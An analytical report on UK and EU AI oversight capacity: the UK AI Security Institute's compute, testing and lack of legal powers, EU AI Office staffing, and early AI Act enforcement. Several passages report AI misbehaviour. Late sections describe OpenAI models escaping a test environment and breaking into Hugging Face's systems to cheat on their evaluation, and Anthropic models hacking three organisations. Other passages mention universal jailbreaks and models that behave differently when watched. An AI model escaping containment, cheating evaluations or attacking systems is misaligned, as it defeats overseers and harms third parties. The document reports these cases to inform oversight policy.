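A government can cancel a promised supercomputer before it is built, as happened with the one planned for Edinburgh. Sunak's government chose the site in October 2023 and promised £800 million for a computer capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The Labour government cancelled it in August 2024, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money, then revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

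This project produced two false signals. The 2023 announcement suggested that new computing capacity was coming, but it was no nearer 20 months later. The 2024 cancellation looked permanent but lasted ten months. Ministers said they cancelled the project because it had no budget. That is the most useful detail for a forecaster, because it could have been checked in 2023 and a funded promise would have been much harder to drop.

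The episode also had little visible effect on the institute, which grew to about 90 technical staff and tested dozens of models without the Edinburgh machine. National computing projects mainly serve science and industry, so a government may build a large computer without doing any AI oversight. It may also test models thoroughly without owning a large computer.

The AI Security Institute nevertheless lists among its resources priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the national AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, and the exascale programme, which includes Edinburgh. That is about 23 times its yearly budget. But the £1.5 billion is the value of programmes shared with other users, and priority access doesn't specify how many hours of computing the institute gets. The department's annual report similarly counts "committing £1 billion" to expand the AI Research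 Resource twentyfold as one of the year's successes, although the commitment, which may well lead to more machines, was still only an announcement when the report came out.

Government computers have a more basic limit as a tool for oversight. The institute can run open-weight models on its own machines, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep their models' trained parameters private and let testers use the models only through the companies' own computers. Testing those models is limited by how much access the institute can buy or is given, which a bigger computer in Bristol doesn't increase.

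Under the October 2026 package, the new biosecurity laboratory is to receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, in addition to public money. If an oversight body relied on such credits, the companies it examined would control part of its capacity to examine them.

Even so, government computers may be getting more useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. As the gap narrows, evaluators can study more dangerous abilities on hardware the government controls.

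### Why the same allocation buys fewer tests

In July 2026, the institute published a briefing on how a test's budget affects its result. The institute argued that nobody should interpret an estimate of a model's cyber risk without knowing how much compute the testers used, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests may underestimate the risk and release a model on false grounds. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

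An AI agent attacking a computer network tries something, reads the result and tries again, and every step costs money. If testers stop the agent after £40 of computing, they may record a failure even though it would have succeeded with £400. A criminal who expects to steal £1 million would have good reason to keep spending past £40.

Suppose, for example, that an oversight body has a fixed £1 million a year to spend on running models. Its standard cyber test has 50 tasks, and the model attempts each one ten times, for a total of 500 attempts.

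| Spending limit per attempt | Cost of testing one model | Models tested per year |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | £20,000 | 50 |
| £400 | £200,000 | 5 |
| £4,000 | £2,000,000 | None in full |

The body could keep testing 50 models at the £400 limit by allowing one attempt per task instead of ten, but it would miss abilities that appear only some of the time. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) with ten attempts and 20% with one. An attacker can keep trying, so the 89% figure is closer to the real danger.

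Even a cost increase of less than tenfold could sharply reduce the number of tests the institute can run. If the price of an informative test doubled every year, an allocation that paid for 40 tests in 2026–27 would pay for five in 2029–30, the last year of the institute's £240 million settlement. Prices for using any given model tend to fall, but an oversight body has to test the newest models and let them work for longer.

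This makes the number of models tested a less reliable indicator than it used to be. An institute could raise that number each year by running cheaper tests on each model. A better indicator is the number of models tested with a budget comparable to a serious attacker's, which forecasters can calculate only if the institute publishes its spending limits along with its results.

### What the tests led to

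The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That month it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of tests to measure how fast models were improving in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and software engineering. The department's July 2026 report repeats the figure of more than 30 models, so it doesn't show how the pace of testing has changed since.

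The tests have affected what companies do. The institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. Some were universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards on almost any question. Davies's team needed about six hours to make OpenAI's newest chatbot give hacking advice. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This account comes from the institute's own staff, but companies have little reason to keep working with a tester whose findings they can't use.

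The best-known case was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. In its tests around that time, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that takes a skilled person about 20 hours.

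Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In the middle of the same month, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The timing suggests the Mythos tests influenced the warning, though Anthropic's announcement could also have prompted it.

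A clearer link between the institute and a prime minister appeared in late November 2026, when De Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. They said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that the prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter. He quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

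The letter was probably not the only reason for the committee. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and a cyberattack had just forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. Weeks earlier, he had also made AI a central theme of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Still, the letter shows that the institute can bring an alarming judgment to the prime minister and have him repeat it in public.

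The institute's freedom to report has limits, though, and it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. It was also slow to answer Parliament. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, that MPs waited almost two months for a reply to a request to meet, and that the institute then offered a date when they were away.

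### What it cannot do without a law

The institute has no power to make a company do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published in November, praised its expertise and then listed ten gaps in British law. Most of them limit the institute directly. Without a statute, neither it nor any other British body can:

- require a company to hand over a model before release;
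- check a company's safety claims independently if the company objects;
- make a company report a serious incident;
- delay or stop the release of a model that fails its tests.

Its researchers also receive no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. They can study how a finished model behaves but must infer much of the rest.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that British access took 17 days to recover. The institute's budget and staff did not change during that time, so a forecaster tracking only those would have missed that it had temporarily lost much of its ability to test unreleased models.

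A British statute would give the companies a legal reason to refuse such a request, and would give the institute rules to enforce against any company that wants to sell in Britain. It would not remove the risk entirely, because the companies are mostly American and could obey the US government first.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. More than two years after the election, MPs found that the country still had no legislative framework for such models. The government funded the institute throughout this time, which suggests that a government's willingness to fund testing is poor evidence that it will pass laws binding AI companies.

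A more specific signal appeared in October 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This proposal deserves more weight than the manifesto because ministers had to draft a text and put it before Parliament, in a bill already under way. The clause is not yet law, and Parliament could narrow it before passing it.

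*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech Narayan (2026) gave that month as AI minister, compared the institute's task to regulating factories during the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them, and that in 1833 it created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. The institute has the reverse problem, with more than 100 technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

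## The EU AI Office: job postings, pay and unfilled posts

The European Union passed its AI law before hiring the people to enforce it. In May 2024, the European Commission said its new AI Office would employ 140 people. The office reached that size some time between September 2025 and June 2026, but only about half of its staff work in the two units that enforce the law. The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty for more than two years.

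### When the 140 arrived

Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (2024) described the office as a restructuring of an existing unit, with some 80 of the 140 people still to be recruited. The other 60 already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the remaining posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The Irish Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) did not make clear that many posts were unfilled. It reported that the office would have more than 140 staff "when it begins work on 16 June", which was 18 days away.

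| Date | Staff in the whole office | Growth as a share of the 80 new posts | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | 0% | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| December 2024 | About 85 | 31% | – |
| May 2025 | 100 | 50% | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | 81% | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 53 more, for a new task |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | 100% | – |

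The December 2024 figure comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Voss (2024) called the office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules*. The count of 100 comes from Kroet (2025), *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, and the next count comes from Transformer. The latest comes from a Commission reply to Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

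The percentages exclude the original 60 people. Dividing 85 by 140 would give a conversion rate of 61% for December 2024, although the Commission had added only about 25 of the 80 people it needed.

All these counts cover the whole office. It had five units in June 2024, and the European Commission listed six by May 2026, so some of the staff growth may have come from moving people into the office instead of recruiting them.

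The AI Office reached 140 staff up to two years later than the Gazette had indicated. Measured against the later target of the end of 2025, it was at most about six months late and may have been on time, since nobody published the date when it passed 140. It reached that number between 16 and 25 months after the announcement.

The September 2025 plan was less successful. It called for another 35 recruits by the end of that year, which would have brought the office to about 160 staff. In June 2026, half a year after the deadline, the office had just over 140, so it had grown by roughly 15, or 43% of the planned increase. Recruitment may have been higher than this, since net growth doesn't count recruits who replaced people who left.

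### How many people supervise AI models

The office also funds robotics research and promotes uses of AI in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. Voss estimated in December 2024 that only about 30 of its 85 staff worked specifically on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 staff across units A2 (regulation and compliance) and A3 (safety of the most advanced models) by the end of 2025.

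The two units had a total of 71 people around 1 August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If Voss's 30 people were in the same units, enforcement staff more than doubled in 20 months and accounted for about three quarters of the office's growth. The whole office grew by about two thirds over the same period, so a forecaster who watched only the total would have missed most of the improvement in enforcement staffing.

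Voss says that in December 2023 the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the Act. Despite the improvement, the two units had only 71 people in total more than two and a half years later.

Several other figures for mid-2026 look contradictory because they describe different groups:

- **36** is the staff of the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. This is almost certainly the safety unit.
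- **Over 40** is the Commission's own figure for the safety unit, from its June reply to Parliament.
- **71** is the safety and compliance units together, which leaves about 30 to 35 people for compliance.

The gap between 36 and "over 40" could reflect departures or different ways of counting temporary staff and seconded national experts, so it doesn't show that the unit was shrinking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that The New York Times put the unit at about 40 people in late September. Forecasters can assume that about 40 people supervise the most advanced models and about 70 enforce the Act.

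### One hiring plan, reported three times

Bertuzzi reported in November 2025 that the EU AI Office wanted 53 more staff (*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). A month later, the Commission told member states that it could find 15 of them by moving existing staff (presentation in Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), which left 38 to recruit.

The number 38 appeared again at the end of July 2026, when Fortune (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the office "with an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". Politis reported at about the same time that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the safety and compliance units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. These are very probably the same posts, so adding the three reports together would give 131 recruits when the plan was for 38.

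Fortune's wording could also be read to mean that the 38 people had been hired. Forkast, a news site, interpreted the vacancies as preparation for a wave of enforcement in the last quarter of 2026. The posts are for 2027, so existing staff would have to handle any such enforcement.

More staff will not necessarily mean closer supervision of frontier models. The Commission asked for the 53 people because the office was about to take over from national authorities the job of supervising many AI products, such as chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model. The Commission estimated that national authorities would have needed the equivalent of 117 full-time staff for this work. The office started it in August 2026, but the extra staff will not arrive until some months later.

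### Why vacancies did not quickly become staff

A vacancy has to survive several stages before someone starts work, and the office was losing candidates at each of them.

The first is pay. Transformer found in September 2025 that recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI specialists earn. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to offer an exceptional candidate more.

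Pay explains less of the gap between Brussels and London. The UK institute pays up to about $195,000, but British tax and national insurance take more than a third of a salary that size, while EU staff pay little tax. Take-home pay at the top of the two scales may therefore be fairly close.

The requirement to hire EU citizens rules out many of the remaining candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small. She said that many of the best had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

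The rule has exceptions, but using them is politically risky. In 2023, the Commission used one to appoint an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from Emmanuel Macron, the French president.

Managers then face pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, the EU staffing specialist, doubted that any formal quota exists and described "an implicit political desire" for staff with diverse perspectives. Even an informal preference can slow hiring. If the best two candidates for a small team come from a country that already has many people in the office, a manager may look further before making an offer.

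The hiring procedure takes several months. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk. People with the most alternatives are the most likely to do this, so a slow procedure probably lowers the quality of recruits as well as their number.

Some people leave after arriving. At least two members of the office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to their LinkedIn profiles.

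The obstacles delayed the office's growth and probably made it harder to find senior scientists, but the office still built a technical team with some strong specialists. It hired 27 technologists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the safety unit's first member, and others came from Google and the UK institute.

### Two senior posts

The AI Office opened in June 2024 without a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, who was to guide the testing of general-purpose models. Both appointments were expected to be announced that summer, according to an internal source cited in Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

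The post of AI safety head at the AI Office stayed open for 18 months. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that it had gone to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. His background suits running a unit inside the Commission, but it meant the office still needed a senior scientist.

Filling the post of lead scientific adviser took 25 months. The Commission first looked among its own staff, as the title of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* indicates. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable AI scientist. They pointed out that the British and American AI safety institutes had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI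 researchers within months, and argued that a well-qualified adviser would help attract other talented staff.

The Commission advertised the adviser post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications. But in May 2025 it still had not filled the post, and said it would prefer a European.

The European Commission finally announced Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor two days before the office's enforcement powers began. He studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His biography in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes research at Stanford and a post at TU Delft, but no job at an AI company. The Commission's list of the scientific panel that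 advises the office puts him under Italy, so the Commission recruited an EU citizen who was working in the UK.

For a forecaster in early 2025, the two vacancies were better evidence of how long it would take to recruit senior technical people than of whether the office would grow. The safety unit hired many of its staff without a permanent head, and the office came close to its overall target. The internal source had expected a wait of a few months at most, but the waits were several times longer.

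### Whether 70 people are enough

In 2026, news about Claude Mythos Preview prompted Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, to ask the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, replied that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, also supported the Commission's work.

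This is useful but incomplete evidence of competence. "Most" of about 40 people could mean anything from 21 to 39, and even 39 is far fewer than the UK institute's 100-plus technical staff. A computer science degree also doesn't show that someone can design a test for a model that may behave differently when watched. A published evaluation by the office would be stronger evidence. The 60 independent experts on the office's scientific panel add knowledge, but they are advisers with other jobs. The panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

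The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Christoph doesn't give the calculation behind this figure, so it deserves less weight than the Institute for Progress's estimate for the US center, which sets out its tasks and costs. Pour Demain also campaigns for stronger enforcement. In November 2026, it co-signed an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

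AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, reported that eight think tanks had asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030. This figure probably repeats the earlier estimate, and the article compares it with the 36 people in one unit as if that unit were the whole enforcement team.

Two comparisons suggest that 160 is at least a reasonable order of magnitude. The UK institute has about 250 staff, and Virkkunen had promised that the team enforcing the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, would reach 200 by the end of 2025.

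The office could reach 160 staff without recruiting much faster. Its safety and compliance units gained about two people a month between December 2024 and August 2026, and at that rate they would have about 155 by the start of 2030. But the Commission's present plan would bring them only to about 110, so the Commission would have to create around 50 more posts to reach 160. The gap is probably larger, because some compliance staff work on parts of the Act that don't concern general-purpose models.

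### What an outsider should count

Vacancy notices are the earliest indicator to appear and the easiest to count. As with budget requests, finding none is more informative than finding some. If the office takes several months to recruit and has advertised nothing, it is unlikely to be much bigger in six months.

Data on job offers would be a better signal because they would show how many candidates refuse, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders are left with arrivals and departures, which are most useful when considered together. Suppose the office fills 28 of its 38 new posts by the end of 2027 and ten of the present 71 people leave. It would have filled 74% of the new posts, but the two units would have grown by only 18 people, less than half the announced increase.

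The best single indicator is therefore the number of people working in the safety and compliance units on a stated date. MEPs can ask the Commission for this number, as Müller did, and asking every six months would produce a time series that nobody now has. They should also ask how many of those people have technical jobs, and how many staff have joined and how many have left since the last answer. LinkedIn can show some departures sooner, though it misses people who don't update their profiles.

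Senior technical appointments deserve a separate entry because they are easy to verify and a long vacancy shows that the office is struggling to attract scientists or agree on a candidate. But two posts are too few to forecast the office's size, and what they reveal about its quality depends on who fills them.

The 2024 recruitment gives a starting point for the next forecast. A year after announcing 80 new posts, the office had grown by 40 people. If the two units also grow by half the number of posts advertised in the summer of 2026, they will have about 90 people in the summer of 2027. Adding all the advertised posts to the existing staff would give 109.

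## The EU AI Act: legal powers, deadlines and delays

Unlike the UK institute, the EU has a law that binds AI companies. The AI Act gave the European Commission power over developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests 22 days later. But most member states appear to have missed the deadline for setting up national supervision, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI products by 12 to 16 months. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of any model developer under the Act.

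### What the Commission can do to a developer

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI products. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the EU AI Office. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are powerful enough to threaten, for example, public security or democratic processes. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

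The Commission's four main powers escalate from asking questions to taking a model off the market or fining its developer:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data | The developer writes the answers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access that can include source code | It must first find the information insufficient, or have a systemic risk to investigate |
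| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It needs grounds, such as a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine comes after the breach, and often long after |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores an information request under Article 91 or refuses access to a model under Article 92.

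A company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission can restrict a dangerous model only after it learns of the danger and builds a case.

The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding access or corrective measures. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such commitments could change a company's behaviour much faster than a fine, but they could also be vague, and outsiders could not tell until they saw the text.

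The Act as adopted also gave developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to check which of their models benefit from this transitional period. The extra time matters less each month because the most dangerous models are usually the newest.

Besides reviewing documents, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). An engineer, for example, may know about a failed test that the company never documented.

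### Which deadlines the EU met

| Rule | Date in the Act as adopted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | February 2025 | Applied on time |
| Member states name their authorities and contact points | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 contact points listed by March 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year |
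| The Commission's powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Began on time |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Applied on time, but existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk AI systems sold on their own | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

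The new dates for high-risk AI come from 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Most of the dates that held were ones on which a rule or power took effect, which happens automatically unless legislators change the law. The member states' deadline was different because 27 governments each had to act to meet it.

Each government had to designate two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the organisations that check high-risk AI products before sale. A market surveillance authority checks products already on sale, can impose fines and serves as the country's single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 member states (30%) in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

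The list is a rough measure of supervision because a government might have chosen an authority without reporting a contact point, or reported a contact point that had no staff for the work. The shortfall also had little direct effect on the supervision of frontier models, which the Act leaves to the Commission.

It was, however, a good leading indicator of delay. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission blamed the late designation of national authorities and of the organisations that check products, as well as a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply. A count of national authorities in August 2025 would have given warning of the postponement a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

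In its explanation, the Commission leaves out some of its own responsibility for the delay. The same proposal listed 12 sets of guidelines that the Commission was still preparing, including guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to Uuk, a year later it was still collecting comments on one of them, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The Commission also had an economic reason to want a delay. It presented the proposal as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that the changes could save €297 million to €433 million. Missing capacity was a cause of the postponement, but probably not the only one.

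The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The final dates are fixed, which makes planning easier for companies but makes the dates a weaker indicator of readiness. If many countries still lack working authorities in early 2027, pressure for another delay is likely.

### Why the Commission's own date held

The 2 August 2026 date for general-purpose models was easier to keep because only one institution had to be ready and the developers had already been subject to the duties for a year. The missing standards also mattered less, because companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed a code of practice that describes how to meet those duties.

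The Digital Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over model developers, so headlines about a delay to the AI Act were misleading for anyone forecasting oversight of frontier models. The Omnibus did affect that oversight indirectly, by giving the AI Office many more AI products to supervise.

The Commission gained the right to evaluate a model on 2 August, as scheduled, but meeting that date did not require testers, computers or secure laboratories. Having the right therefore does not show that the Commission can evaluate a model well.

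### The Hugging Face break-in

The law's first test began before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

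Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* called the Hugging Face case a real-world example of the systemic risks the Act was designed to address. The case combined two of those risks, loss of control over AI and a cyberattack.

Brando Benifei, an MEP who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says OpenAI also disclosed it to the AI Office. It is unclear whether the office heard before the public did. In both accounts, the information came from OpenAI, whose models had escaped, and the office did not discover the break-in itself.

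Company reporting works only if companies and the AI Office agree on what to report. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident discovered later, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. The number of reports the office receives is therefore a poor guide to the number of incidents.

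**Whether the law covers testing before release.** The case for an exemption rests on three definitions, which Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sets out:

1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
2. A "provider", the party that has the duties, is someone who places a model on the market.
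3. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

Together, these suggest that the EU doesn't require a developer to test a model, report incidents involving it or take cybersecurity measures until the model reaches the market. An experimental model that escaped from a laboratory would fall outside the rules, regardless of how much damage it did.

The best argument on the other side comes from Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic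 replies as probes loom*).

The exemption looks strongest for a start-up that has never released a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so they are providers whatever the status of the model being tested. It is unclear whether their duties extend to a separate, unreleased model, and only a court can settle that. The answer will matter more as companies do more of their work with unreleased models.

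In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission acknowledged that companies and others had asked for guidance on the Act's research exemptions. It promised to prioritise guidance for research on medicines and medical devices. That was reasonable at the time, but it did not clarify how the exemptions apply to an AI company testing a model that can hack.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu counted more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. In May, Christoph had suggested that early requests to many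 companies would show that the AI Office meant to supervise routinely instead of waiting for a failure. The August requests fit that description, though the summer's incidents had also given the office good reason to send them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

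About 11 weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report of that demand. In that time, OpenAI published its own account, and outside investigators found that OpenAI staff had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May but let training continue, according to Huxiu. The public learned most of the important facts from OpenAI and those investigators before the Commission formally asked about the case.

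On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. As of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson had said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. On that account, it had requested information from the two companies under Article 91 but had not yet evaluated a model, ordered corrective measures or imposed a fine.

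### How the pace compares with the Digital Services Act

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission enforces against the largest online platforms and search engines. The DSA began to apply to them in August 2023.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply to the companies | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
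| First formal investigation | December 2023, after almost four months | Expected in December 2026 or January 2027, after four to six months |
| First fine | December 2025, after about 27 months | None yet |

The Commission opened its first DSA investigation against X, formerly Twitter, and also issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter and takes as long as it did with X, a fine would come around the end of 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

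One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the AI Office could move slower or faster. According to Christoph, the DSA team was larger and could draw on years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office has only about 70 people in its two enforcement units, and its first cases depend on an unresolved legal question. But it had a year between the start of companies' duties and the start of its own powers, and the DSA team had no such gap. The basic facts of the break-in are also public, and OpenAI does not deny them.

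American pressure could delay a fine more than staffing or law could. ABC News noted that recent EU penalties on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump.

Changes in company behaviour are a better indicator than the date of the first fine. In 2024, less than four months after the Commission opened a Digital Services Act case about a TikTok rewards programme, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The AI Act also allows binding commitments. If OpenAI committed to isolate its test systems from the internet and let outside experts check them, the EU would gain more than from a fine two years later.

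The Commission can also use the DSA itself in some AI cases, since it has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. But the DSA covers risks from how people use a service, such as effects on elections or children. It does not regulate how companies build or train models, as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface points out in an analysis that Uuk summarised. The DSA would therefore be of little use against an agent that escapes during testing.

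### Does a mandate build capacity or hide the lack of it?

On an optimistic reading, a law with a fixed date forces a government to prepare. The AI Office more than doubled its enforcement staff before the powers began, and the Commission announced the scientific adviser only two days beforehand. It also had channels ready for complaints and whistleblowers. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the Commission had been planning to hire since 2024, but the last-minute appointment looks like the effect of a deadline.

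A mandate also gives critics a standard to hold the government to. Axel Voss, the German MEP who had called the office understaffed in 2024, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk reported that the November open letter, co-signed by the think tank Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, market removal and fines to follow the Commission's information requests. The UK institute has no such powers, so critics could not demand the same of it.

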